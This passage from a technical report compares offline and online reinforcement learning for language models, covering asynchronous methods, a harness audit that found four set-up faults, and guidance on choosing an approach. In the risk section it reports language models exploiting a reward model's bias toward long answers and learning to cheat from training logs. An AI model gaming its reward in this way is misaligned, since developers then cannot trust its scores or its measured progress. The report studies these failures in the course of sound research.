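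The PACE method discards finished answers only when too many are waiting. It counts an answer's waiting time in full, but gives less weight to the lag that builds up while the answer is being written if the model still assigns similar probabilities to the text. On six maths benchmarks, PACE raised average accuracy by 18.7% over asynchronous training without the filter, given the same training time. It matched ordinary online training with 47.1% less GPU time. If a similar saving were possible in Oh and colleagues' comparison, DAPO's training time would fall from 17 hours to about nine, which is still three times as long as FPA takes.

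Other methods keep the old text and limit its effect. Li, Ling and colleagues describe M2PO, which constrains the average squared ratio between a token's current and original probabilities so that a few extreme ratios can't dominate an update. OAPL and μ-GRPO go further and learn from text that is hundreds of updates old. Together, these systems cover most of the range between online training and training on a fixed log.

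### How set-up errors can decide a comparison

How much lag training tolerates depends heavily on whether it corrects for old text. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) measured this with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on GSM8K. In each 100-step run, the trainer updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers only every 64 or 96 steps. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its original one, capped at 2. SAN+ gives some tokens less weight without using the original probabilities. The table shows each method's final accuracy over three runs.

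| Method | Updated every 64 steps | Updated every 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | 74–78% | 10–28% |
| TIS | 76–81% | 76–79% |
| SAN+ | 78–79% | 75–77% |

With an interval of 96, the starting model wrote the text for 96 of the 100 steps. Developers could have generated those 12,288 answers in advance, so this was almost offline training with a single pass through the log. Training worked well with a correction. Without one, it failed badly, and a typical token became at least a thousand times less likely than when the sampler wrote it. The experiment had no fully online run for comparison, and GSM8K contains only grade-school problems.

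These are the corrected results. In the original comparison, SAN and its variants had looked better than the standard corrections, and Pan then found four faults in the set-up:

- The program calculated PPO's probability ratios against the current model instead of the model that had written the text. Every ratio was therefore 1, and PPO's limit on large changes never applied. The supposed PPO runs were the uncorrected GRPO runs in the table.
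- A mistake in the launch script meant that all three TIS runs used the same order of data, although their labels gave different random seeds. With this fixed, the average lead of the SAN methods at an interval of 64 was only 0.9 points.
- In a separate training program, a queue supplied the same batch for the first 33 updates. TIS collapsed to zero reward. With a new batch for every update, it reached 67–68% on held-out problems, against 75–77% for SAN.
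- Two of the losses differed from their written descriptions, so a comparison between them did not test what it was supposed to test.

None of these faults was obvious from the usual training logs. For example, PPO clipped no updates throughout training, which looked like stability. Pan recommends logging the probability ratio between the current model and the model that generated the text, counting the distinct batches, and checking each loss against its equation on a fixed input.

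The study compares offline methods with each other, so it is no evidence that any particular comparison between offline and online training is wrong. But offline-online comparisons involve even more differences in code, and a gap of two or three points from one run of each method is weak evidence. A convincing test would start both methods from the same model, give them the same questions and tuning effort, and count the time spent on generation. It would also choose checkpoints by the same rule and compare the final models at equal answer length.

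### Comparing the risks

Online training corrects new mistakes only if the scores are right, and a frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers diverge from those the reward model was trained on. Tang and colleagues measured this decline in their proxy models during online training and suggest that it partly explains the fall in win rates. Fresh answers help most when an exact checker scores them, or when people keep judging new answers and developers retrain the reward model.

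In Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online runs, the language model learned to exploit the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher. The researchers therefore adjusted for length when they chose a checkpoint. Online training on general requests also lowered accuracy on 500 maths problems from 47.4% to 35.0%, a loss that the reward model's scores did not show. Training on maths and general requests together raised maths accuracy to 57.3% and also improved results on general requests.

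Online training is also more likely to find an exploit. Suppose an exploit appears once in every 100,000 answers. A log of 30,000 answers has a 26% chance of containing it, while an online run that generates a million answers is almost certain to produce it. A fixed log gains no new examples, but repeated training on the examples it already contains can still make the exploit common.

Developers can inspect a log before training, but they can't read all of it. A log the size of Lu and colleagues' contains about 600 million tokens if its answers average 20,000. Developers therefore have to rely on samples and automatic searches, which find known exploits more easily than new ones. A model can learn to cheat even from a log without exploits, as the experiment with filtered programming solutions showed.

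Tang and colleagues' win-rate curves are the closest thing here to a direct test, and they show that offline training was no safer than online training. Both methods over-optimised the same preference data, and the online policies were generally better at any given distance from the starting model. Training on a fixed log may still be safer against exploits that a model has to discover, but the experiments included none.

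### What developers use

According to Swamy and colleagues, by early 2025 the developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used online reinforcement learning. They add that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason by training on text they generated during training. Work on asynchronous systems in 2026, including PACE, which came partly from ByteDance, has focused on making online training more efficient.

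Large projects also use offline methods. Oh and colleagues report that LG AI Research adopted SimPER in 2025 for the later training of its models. SimPER learns from stored pairs and makes the same updates as the plain method with scores of +1 and −1. PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 used offline training as a final stage for an already strong model. These examples show that both approaches are in use, but are too few to establish how common each one is or how much it contributed to the finished models.

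The choice depends mainly on the evaluator, the model's starting ability and the cost of generating text.

| Conditions | Suitable approach | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model already solves many of the problems, and computing time is limited | Offline | One log can support many training runs |
| Attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous to make | Offline | Training needs no new attempts |
| An exact checker is available, and the log has few successes on the hardest problems | Online | The checker can reward solutions that the log lacks |
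| People can keep judging new answers | Online, with regular retraining of the reward model | New judgements can correct the reward model's errors |
| The only evaluator is a frozen reward model | Short offline rounds, with people reading answers between them | People can find exploits before the next round reinforces them |
| An exact checker is available, but continual updates to the generating copy are inconvenient | Semi-online, with an update every 10 to 100 steps | On maths, this worked about as well as online training |
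| Answers vary greatly in length, and many processors are available | Asynchronous online training with a correction for old text | Processors spend less time waiting for the longest answers |
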